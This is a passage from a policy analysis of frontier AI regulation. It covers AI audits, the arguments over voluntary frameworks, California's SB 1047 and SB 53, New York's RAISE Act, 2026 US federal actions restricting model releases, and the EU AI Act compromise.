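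Auditors would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the developers' own staff. King expects a market for auditors to draw in former engineers from AI companies, staff from government safety institutes and veterans of the insurance industry. Better pay and guaranteed work should attract some of them. But former engineers may own shares in the companies they audit. The engrossed Illinois text prohibits a financial interest between the developer and the audit firm. It requires the firm to disclose any conflicts among its individual staff and explain how it manages them.

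The shortage matters less for compliance audits, since a careful person with some technical help can check whether the promised tests took place. The FRONTIER Act takes advantage of this by reserving adequacy reviews for a few very large companies. Illinois also gave auditors about 18 months between the law's signing and the date the audit duty begins. There seem to be enough people to staff a handful of good reviews, but it is much harder to find reviewers who have never worked for a developer and don't hope to.

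Auditors also need access that fits what they are asked to judge. The Illinois text gives them access to "materials", which is suitable for checking documents and test records, but it doesn't expressly let them run new tests on the model. A reviewer judging adequacy would often need to run such tests, preferably on a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Without them, the reviewer would mostly be judging the company's account of its own tests. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting this need because it lets verifiers see a company's full operations.

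Behavioural testing would still have its limits even if auditors had full access. A licensed verifier who approves a company's precautions against loss of control can say, at most, that they look adequate by current methods. The public might take the approval to mean more than that, particularly if the company advertises that it passed. Compliance audits carry the same risk, because "independently audited" sounds like a statement about the model even when the auditor checked only whether the company kept its promises.

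### Whether approval protects a company in court

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies certify AI developers. If a terrorist used a certified developer's model in an attack, the victims generally couldn't win a tort claim against the developer for that misuse. This protection gives companies a reason to join.

The exchange has a serious drawback. Negligence law gives a company a reason to take any sensible precaution, including ones that no certifier has thought of. A certificate that protects the company weakens that reason, and victims may have to bear the loss themselves. Ball answers that companies would have to meet a heightened standard of care to get the protection. Since negligence claims are likely to be weak in such cases, the exchange could be a good one if the certifiers are strict, but lenient certifiers would leave the public with very little in return for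 giving up its right to sue.

A compulsory audit doesn't need such a reward, and Illinois doesn't offer one. The engrossed text preserves duties and remedies under other laws, though it doesn't create a new private right to sue. An audit may even increase a company's legal exposure. Cooley warns that the findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, or a "roadmap" for regulators.

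Outside audits give companies a good reason to fix problems before the auditor arrives, but also a reason to write less down. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. A company that ran its most worrying tests through its lawyers might argue that an auditor had no right to see the results.

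## The case for leaving frameworks voluntary

Many opponents of the first state laws wanted companies to manage severe risks but didn't want states to make this a legal duty. R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a letter to New York's legislative leaders from think tanks and trade groups, including R Street, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. The signatories asked the state to encourage good industry practice, support safety research and enforce existing laws against people who misuse AI. They opposed an early version of the RAISE Act that included annual audits, but Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53.

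### Fifty sets of rules

A developer normally releases the same model across the whole country, so the strictest state can set the rules for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislators. The signatories warned that New York would become a "de facto national regulator". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed the letter, compares state laws in the libertarian magazine Reason to laboratory experiments, which work only as long as the fumes stay under the hood.

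Writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a constitutional argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts have concluded that it also limits state laws that burden this trade, even when Congress has not passed a law on the subject. Courts can strike down a state law if its burdens on interstate trade are clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

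In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, partly because farmers could raise separate pigs for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers often have neither option. If a company in Seattle publishes a model's weights, it can't stop someone from using the model in New York. They would leave regulation of the national market to Congress and have states police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination.

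They also think compliance costs fall hardest on startups, which may have no lawyer on staff. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. Project Liberty (2025) reported that Collin McCune, also of Andreessen Horowitz, warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups".

This complaint doesn't fit SB 53 well, because only large developers have to write a framework, and a startup that never trains a frontier model has no duties as a developer. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected that the bill was too lenient on small developers. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. CCIA had also signed the New York letter complaining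 about burdens on "upstart" developers.

The argument about conflicting state rules is better, though its force depends on how much the rules differ. Downey and Sepe, who work on state policy for CCIA, warned of a "medley of compliance burdens" from California and New York. Since New York amended its act, one framework can serve both states. Some state duties still differ; for example, New York requires registration and Illinois requires audits. A large developer can probably afford these, but the cost would grow if many more states added requirements.

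### Paperwork and compelled speech

Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that these laws would make anyone safer. They say a malicious developer could offer a harmful product as long as it had a compliance department to follow the procedures. Americans for Responsible Innovation saw much the same weakness in SB 53 but wanted stronger rules. Perault and Ramaswamy instead conclude that states should not regulate model development, because assessing catastrophic risks could take time away from fixing more ordinary safety problems.

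The two sides largely agree that a published framework doesn't guarantee safety, but they disagree about what publication is for. If its purpose is to give lawmakers evidence for better rules, as the California report argued, publication could be worth the burden even if the first frameworks prevent very little harm. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks the later rules would also be bad.

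NetChoice also raised a free-speech objection. Its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) relied on a federal appeals court's 2024 ruling that California had compelled speech by making businesses give opinions about the potential harms of their websites. If courts extended that reasoning to frontier AI, they could strike down even a very light disclosure law. The comparison seems weak for a framework, which mostly describes what a company does. It is stronger for the summaries of catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires, because those call for a company to judge how harmful its product might be.

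### Security, China and the next law

States are also badly placed to judge some of the most serious risks. Federal intelligence agencies know more than any state office about which foreign groups are attacking American networks, and they can't share much of what they know. California's trade groups added that the confidential summaries of internal risk would attract hackers and foreign governments, so collecting them could make people less safe.

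Competition with China makes delay more harmful. Kevin Frazier told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall American AI while the country's adversaries pressed ahead. If the American lead is only a few months, a rule that delays each release by several weeks would erase much of it.

Both arguments are much stronger against a licensing system than against SB 53, which allows redactions for national security and doesn't require approval before a release.

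The signatories of the New York letter also worried about the precedent the RAISE Act would set for later laws. Even a light law creates definitions, reporting channels and a responsible office, and legislators can add duties to these more easily than they can start from nothing. A company that could accept SB 53's requirements might therefore still have opposed it. Illinois's audits and the proposal in AB 1 for evaluators inside companies suggest that this worry was reasonable, though people who want stronger rules would see the ease of adding duties as an advantage.

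### The federal alternative

The Trump administration agreed with much of this. It wanted companies to cooperate with federal agencies voluntarily, and it tried to stop states from regulating AI. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, quotes a White House post that rejected oversight of models because of its "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

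Voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already provided one part of the alternative. In May 2026, many other leading developers joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving CAISI access to models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute argues that the government therefore doesn't need coercive powers. The president also had no clear legal authority to require testing, as Dean Ball and Frazier discussed in an interview for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

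On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a broader scheme:

1. The government develops classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
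3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

The order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which could be earlier than public release, where King & Spalding places them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. Trump had postponed signing a broader version on May 21, reportedly after calls from former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Daily Signal). Under the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

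At its best, this scheme would let government experts with classified knowledge examine a dangerous model before its release and help defenders prepare, which SB 53 doesn't do. But the order covers only cyber capabilities. It wouldn't penalize a developer that never tested whether its model can help make a biological weapon, or require that developer to tell the public anything.

### The models that disappeared

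Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because a public chatbot can't easily check its users' citizenship.

On June 26, the department cleared Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. Anthropic's two models returned on July 1, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

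In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's piece for the Center for American Progress, gives the reasons. Without explicit authority from Congress, officials were deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the company could release it to everyone, which is most of what a licensing agency does. OpenAI agreed to its restrictions, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

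Others reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

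The label seems right about how the two companies had to behave, but it describes the law less accurately. A true licence requirement would make it illegal to release any covered model without permission, and the order created no such rule. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. The main objection is to the secrecy. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, and that Protect Democracy sued over its request for information about the framework. Conner points out that without public rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse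 it to the other.

These events undercut several arguments against state laws. Hedger had complained that developers couldn't know what New York meant by "unreasonable risk", but they could know even less about unpublished federal criteria. Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of a broad launch, while SB 53 gives the state no power to delay a release. Stratfor warned that the federal restrictions could help Chinese competitors. By late June some people in the industry were wishing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

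Defenders of voluntary frameworks can fairly reply that the trouble came from coercion. A truly voluntary scheme would have left Anthropic free to keep its models online. State laws wouldn't have prevented the episode either, since California can't overrule federal export controls. The country lacked a federal statute defining when officials could stop a release and how a company could challenge them. The episode therefore supports a federal law more than it supports SB 53.

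### Whether companies kept their promises in 2023

If frameworks stay voluntary, the public has to rely on companies to keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the eight commitments that companies first made in July 2023. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

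| Signatories | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| First seven, July 2023 | 69.0% | OpenAI, 83.3% |
| Next eight, September 2023 | 44.6% | IBM, 53.3% |
| Apple, July 2024 | 13.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
| All 16 | 53.3% | OpenAI, 83.3% |

Companies scored best on marking AI-generated content, but half of them got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. They scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because they list Palantir among the companies with no points but give it full marks in their results table. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments, including biological ones.

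A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have protected its weights well without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues didn't compare these companies with any under a legal duty, so the scores can't show how much difference a law would have made.

The voluntary approach also looks better if one counts only the companies that frontier laws mainly target. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The six documented most of what they had promised, even though they faced no penalty for failing to. But they may have been doing much of it anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments already suited the way they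 worked.

Even for those six companies, outsiders couldn't confirm roughly a quarter of the items. Companies also judged themselves generously. For example, Meta said that publishing material about its models met its commitment to share information with other companies and governments, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would help with this problem.

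Making the promises legally binding would have helped less with the vaguest ones, such as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy". The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because the wording was ambiguous.

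## Whether state lawmakers could have passed more

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a much stricter bill by the same author. New York's governor then agreed to sign the RAISE Act only if legislators rewrote it to resemble SB 53. State lawmakers probably could not have gone beyond companies' own frameworks to ban the release of dangerous models, since neither governor accepted such a ban. It is much less clear whether they could have required outside audits and set higher fines, because California's negotiators gave up both before anyone found out whether Newsom would sign them.

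### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the first version would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that each one "lacks hazardous capabilities". By the time the bill passed, its main standard was reasonable care.

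The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later summarised the bill. It covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training, with cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the whole system down
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place
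- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk
- hire an outside auditor to check that it complied with the law

A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set auditing standards and updated the list of models covered. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum for a first offence would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

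SB 1047 and SB 53 both relied on safety protocols that companies wrote themselves, but SB 1047 also included a legal standard that a protocol could fail to meet. Under SB 1047, a company that had never promised a biological-weapons test would still have had to assess its model for critical harm. Wiener told a committee in July 2025 that he had thought mandatory safety testing was reasonable because the large laboratories had all committed to it already, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, overstated the change when she said SB 53 was "significantly different" because companies would define their own safety protocols.

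Some critics thought SB 1047 was already too weak. One, quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, said amendments had turned a preventive bill into one that dealt with safety only after damage had occurred, and partly blamed Anthropic for the change. This description of the amended bill is slightly exaggerated, since the Assembly committee's summary says the penalties also covered imminent risks to public safety.

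Most of the opposition came from the other direction. San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered against SB 1047. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the tech companies lobbying against California's AI bills that year, and that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and several other federal officials from California also opposed SB 1047. The bill still passed both houses with votes from both parties. Wiener later said that it had become a symbol, and that neither side's arguments had much to do with its contents.

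On September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) vetoed it. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. His main objections were these:

- SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous.
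- It ignored how people used a model, so it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.
- It wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's objection about size can't have been decisive, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on large companies. Trade groups reminded legislators considering SB 53 of that objection, and Newsom signed the bill anyway. His complaint about strict standards better explains the veto, because SB 53 has hardly any. His request for more evidence led to the expert working group whose report became the basis for SB 53.

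Newsom rejected the whole package without mentioning audits or the shutdown requirement, and he asked for "severe consequences for bad actors". So Wiener had little guidance on which parts Newsom might accept. California legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but they haven't done so for more than 40 years.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a small bill to protect whistleblowers and create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37–0, but that vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier models, because the bill didn't yet require safety frameworks. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) hadn't taken a position. Wiener added the framework duties in July, after the working group published its report.

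Bauer-Kahan's committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, then strengthened the bill. It explained its amendments in a 53-page analysis for the July 16 hearing. Companies would have to publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they would do at each one. They would also have to tell the Attorney General within 15 days when a model first reached a threshold. If this had become law, OpenAI would probably have had to report that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, as long as that threshold was in the company's legal framework.

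The committee also added annual outside audits from 2030, which would have given the small auditing industry four years to grow. These would have been compliance audits, but the auditors would also have judged whether a company's protocol was clear enough to support conclusions about its safety practices. The committee compared companies assessing themselves to students grading their own exams. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill 9–0.

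Most of the additions didn't last. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private whether bills can go forward, passed an amended version on August 29. By September 2 the bill's revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, according to an analysis for the Assembly floor. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists another set of amendments on September 5, a week before the final votes.

This table compares the main cuts with the closest objection that appears in the two committee analyses or the July hearing:

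| Version approved in July | Law as signed | Closest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audits from 2030 | No audits | CalChamber said that audits wouldn't make models safer, because developers understand the technology best |
| The Attorney General could change which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes | CalChamber opposed giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" |
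| Companies publish their assessments of risk from internal use | Companies send the state confidential summaries | The trade group TechNet said that disclosures about internal testing could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses |
| Main duties start at $100 million in revenue | They start at $500 million | One opponent complained of burdens on startups, while CalChamber opposed basing duties on a developer's size |
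| Maximum penalty of $10 million | $1 million | CalChamber wanted enforcement to focus on material failures instead of paperwork errors |
| Companies report any theft of model weights | They report it only if it causes death or injury | CalChamber asked for fewer "vague triggers" for incident reports |
| Whistleblower protections include contractors | They cover only certain employees | CalChamber opposed including contractors |
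| Ban on all materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | CalChamber wanted the ban to cover only intentional or reckless statements |

The match is close for audits, contractors and the Attorney General's powers. At the July hearing, CalChamber's Ronak Daylami told legislators that "no one understands this technology better than our own developers" and that a "cottage industry" of auditors wouldn't improve safety. This is the expertise argument, but Newsom's own experts had recommended outside evaluation. By cutting the audit provision, the legislature removed one of the parts of the bill that best reflected the report it was trying to implement.

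The change to the revenue threshold fits the objections less well. Anthropic had proposed a $100 million threshold that July, so a higher one wasn't necessary to win its support. The main trade groups had complained that the bill ignored small companies with dangerous models, but raising the threshold excluded more companies from the main duties. A separate amendment did give smaller frontier developers some basic duties.

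The trade groups also lost some arguments. They had asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. The July version would have allowed 30 days for the least serious ones, but the final law has no such grace period. Even after the maximum penalty fell tenfold to $1 million, the groups called it excessive for a possible paperwork error. They said they would keep opposing the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

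The public knows who was involved in negotiating the bill but not who asked for which changes, so a cut that matches an objection doesn't prove that the objector caused it. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified on September 11 that the last amendments came from negotiations with both the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to CalMatters. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the talks also included advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the paper asked who had made individual edits, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". The paper also reported that a legislative committee withheld its communications with Wiener's office under an exemption that allowed but didn't require it to do so.

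Wiener doesn't appear to have needed the cuts to pass the bill. Bauer-Kahan's committee approved the stronger July version 9–0 and the weaker September version 12–1. The weaker version then got 57 votes in the 80-member Assembly, 16 more than a majority, and passed the Senate 29–8. Some members might have opposed a stronger bill on the floor. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who hadn't voted for SB 1047, voted for SB 53 in July but urged Wiener to settle his differences with the opposition and make sure the governor could support the bill.

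### Why supporters accepted a lighter bill

Senator Scott Wiener's stated aim was to make voluntary commitments compulsory. His office said in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

Anthropic made the same argument in its letter of support, which the Assembly committee reproduced. It wrote that without the bill, laboratories with increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also said the bill would formalise practices it and many competitors already followed, so Anthropic probably gave up little by supporting it.

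SB 53 only partly levels the playing field. Suppose one company spends $50 million on testing and a competitor spends $1 million. The law requires both to publish what they do and then do it. This stops the competitor from promising $50 million of testing and secretly skipping most of it, but the competitor can still openly commit to $1 million and keep its cost advantage. An adequate minimum standard would do more to protect the careful company, so the level-playing-field argument supports a stronger law at least as well as it supports SB 53.

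Anthropic seems to have preferred the lighter approach for other reasons too. In its letter, it contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The company gave Wiener's office technical assistance and spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press (2026), but neither fact shows that it asked for any particular cut.

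Other leading companies were less enthusiastic. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules too. After he signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed its "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" and Meta called it "a positive step", but Lima-Strong notes that neither had openly championed it. Google took no public position. CCIA and Chamber of Progress, trade associations whose members include some of these companies, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Because a trade association could oppose the bill on a company's behalf, the company's own neutrality is weak evidence of what it wanted.

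Wiener also had practical reasons to compromise. He expected nothing from Congress, and he worried that a disaster in an unregulated industry would cause a backlash that could stifle innovation. Most importantly, he had already lost one bill to a veto. In July he told the committee that he needed to "make sure that the Administration is going to be on board".

Suppose Wiener thought Newsom had a 60% chance of signing the July version and a 95% chance of signing the September version. If a veto meant getting nothing, he should have kept the July version only if he thought it was at least about 1.6 times as valuable. These numbers are invented, but a sponsor who reasons this way could make large concessions without ever learning whether the governor would have insisted on them.

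### The rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Legislators had already dropped the bill's audit requirement, as Daylami pointed out to the California committee. But they had kept both its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its maximum penalties, which were ten times those in the later amendments.

The original act also covered more developers and more incidents than SB 53. A developer counted as large if it had spent over $100 million on computing for training, even if it had no revenue. The act also covered companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, a method called knowledge distillation. Lapowsky explains in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the sponsors wanted to include companies like China's DeepSeek. Companies would have had to report incidents that provided "demonstrable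 evidence" of an increased risk, even if no harm had occurred.

The original act was popular. San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators supported it, and cited polls showing support from 84% of New Yorkers.

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that legislators pass "chapter amendments", changes negotiated after the original vote. New York Law Journal (2025) describes this as an alternative to a veto that Governor Kathy Hochul has actively used. In December she sent back a draft that crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She had less than two weeks left to decide on the bill, and one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources summarised her position as "Take it or leave it."

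But Hochul did make some concessions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, more detailed frameworks and a new oversight office. They also seem to have won higher penalties, since Hochul's draft capped all penalties at $1 million and the final amendments allow $3 million for repeat violations. They couldn't save the ban on unsafe releases or the threshold based on training costs. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, later said that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view".

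The legislature had one more chance to keep the stricter law. Hochul signed the original act on December 19, and it would have taken effect if legislators had not passed the amendments in time. They passed them, as they had agreed to. Breaking the agreement would have given Hochul good reason to veto future bills instead of negotiating, so this probably wasn't a realistic way to get a stricter law.

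### The money spent on New York

Industry groups campaigned hard against the act. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the negotiations.

The largest threat came from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). It had more than $100 million, and its main funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It launched an ad against Assemblymember Alex Bores, the act's other sponsor, the same week Hochul sent back her draft. Bores was running for Congress, but the primary was more than six months away. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

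This is only an anonymous guess, and supporters of the act also raised money for Hochul. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, an investor and major backer of Leading the Future. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

Hochul's draft also went further than one of the main lobbying groups wanted. According to Lapowsky's sources, the trade group Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If Hochul had just been following that group's advice, she would probably have kept that wording. Her draft fits better with her wanting to match California, though Axios reported that AI companies and startups had also been urging her to do so.

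Most of the spending against Bores came after the deal. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*. Public First Action, a group linked to Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting him, according to the West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Bores lost the primary to Lasher on June 23, 2026. He said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

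Money spent in 2026 can't have caused a rewrite in December 2025, although the threat of it might have. The result is also weak evidence that supporting AI regulation loses politicians votes, because the group supporting Bores outspent the one attacking him. Fortune (2026) reported that safety-minded groups nationwide had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 elections by late June, compared with $22 million by groups that wanted lighter rules. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the primaries had hardly silenced candidates who favoured AI safety regulation.

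### Which explanations fit

The explanation with the most direct evidence is the governors' veto power. In both states, legislators passed a stricter bill, which the governor then vetoed or had rewritten. Wiener, Irwin and Gounardes all said they had to win the governor's agreement. Veto power explains why sponsors gave way, but not why Newsom and Hochul wanted lighter laws.

Lobbying probably explains part of that. Many of the cuts to SB 53 match industry requests, and *New York Law Journal* says that pressure from technology companies led Hochul to soften the RAISE Act. The evidence from California is more circumstantial, because the records that would show who requested each change aren't public. A governor could also worry about the industry without much prompting from lobbyists. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.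 *San Francisco Public Press* cited a state oversight commission's estimate that AI could be worth an extra $400 billion or more to California by 2030.

Wiener and Anthropic wanted to bind companies with weaker practices without adding much burden for the leaders. This helps explain why lawmakers started from safety frameworks and why Anthropic supported SB 53, but it can't explain the cuts, because audits and higher fines would have put more pressure on careless companies than on those that already kept their promises.

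There is less evidence that lawmakers accepted weaker laws because they feared federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state law. The timing fits in New York, where Hochul sent back her draft in the same week that President Trump promised an executive order creating "One Rulebook" for AI. A New York law that matched California's would also have weakened the complaint that state rules conflict. But neither governor publicly cited preemption as a reason for a lighter law. Wiener cited Congress's failed attempt to stop states from regulating AI as a reason for California to act. When Hochul announced her deal, she said that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

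Some lawmakers also sincerely accepted the argument that companies know their technology best. Bauer-Kahan said that she often heard this from the industry, and that letting companies define their own protocols was "fundamentally the basis of this bill". At the same hearing, however, her committee added audits. She accepted that companies should write the rules but wanted someone else to check whether they followed them. The expertise argument therefore explains why lawmakers chose company frameworks much better than it explains why audits were removed.

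A ban on dangerous releases probably wasn't achievable in either state in 2025. Newsom had vetoed one, and Hochul wouldn't accept one even when she conceded other points. But New York's deal shows that lawmakers could pass stronger rules than SB 53's on reporting, oversight and penalties.

Audits are the requirement that California could most plausibly have added in 2025. Illinois enacted them the following year. California's Senate also voted 31–7 for SB 813, which would create a state commission to oversee private verifiers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Both decisions came after legislators had seen more of what frontier models could do, so they don't prove that Newsom would have accepted audits in 2025. But SB 53's audits had passed committee with no votes against them and were in line with the advice of Newsom's experts.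 They also wouldn't have started until 2030, three years after he was due to leave office.

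## How the European Union reached a similar compromise

The EU has long written detailed safety rules for products such as cars and medical devices, and the European Parliament wanted binding rules for the most capable AI models too. It got binding rules, but they are short, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, under which each company writes its own safety framework.

### The dispute over "mandatory self-regulation"

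The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT and its rivals spread, lawmakers added rules for foundation models, which are large models that companies can adapt to many uses. The version Parliament backed in 2023 would have required makers of generative models to undergo safety checks and publish summaries of the copyrighted material they trained on, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*.

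Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. On November 18, 2023, less than three weeks before a decisive round of talks, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing statutory rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported.

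Under the plan described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and the EU could punish a company only after it had repeatedly broken the code. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the code, although described as "mandatory", would bind only companies that signed up to it.

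The three governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. They also objected to writing untested norms into law, which resembles the American argument that nobody knows enough yet to set good standards.

The first argument works for a program that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on how the employer uses it. It works much less well for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model gets such capabilities in training, and that every product built on it inherits them.

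Protecting national industry was probably also a reason. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that would have faced strict rules for foundation models just as they were trying to catch up with the American developers.

Parliament wanted the rules in the Act itself. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said a few days before the joint paper that one way to unblock the talks might be to leave foundation models out of the text and handle them later through a new AI body and implementing acts (detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law). But he added that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

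The negotiators reached a deal that December, and each side got part of what it wanted. Parliament got legal duties for companies, with fines that don't depend on repeated breaches. The three governments got a code that would supply most of the detail, and the Act's text on dangerous models stayed very general.

### From four duties to a framework

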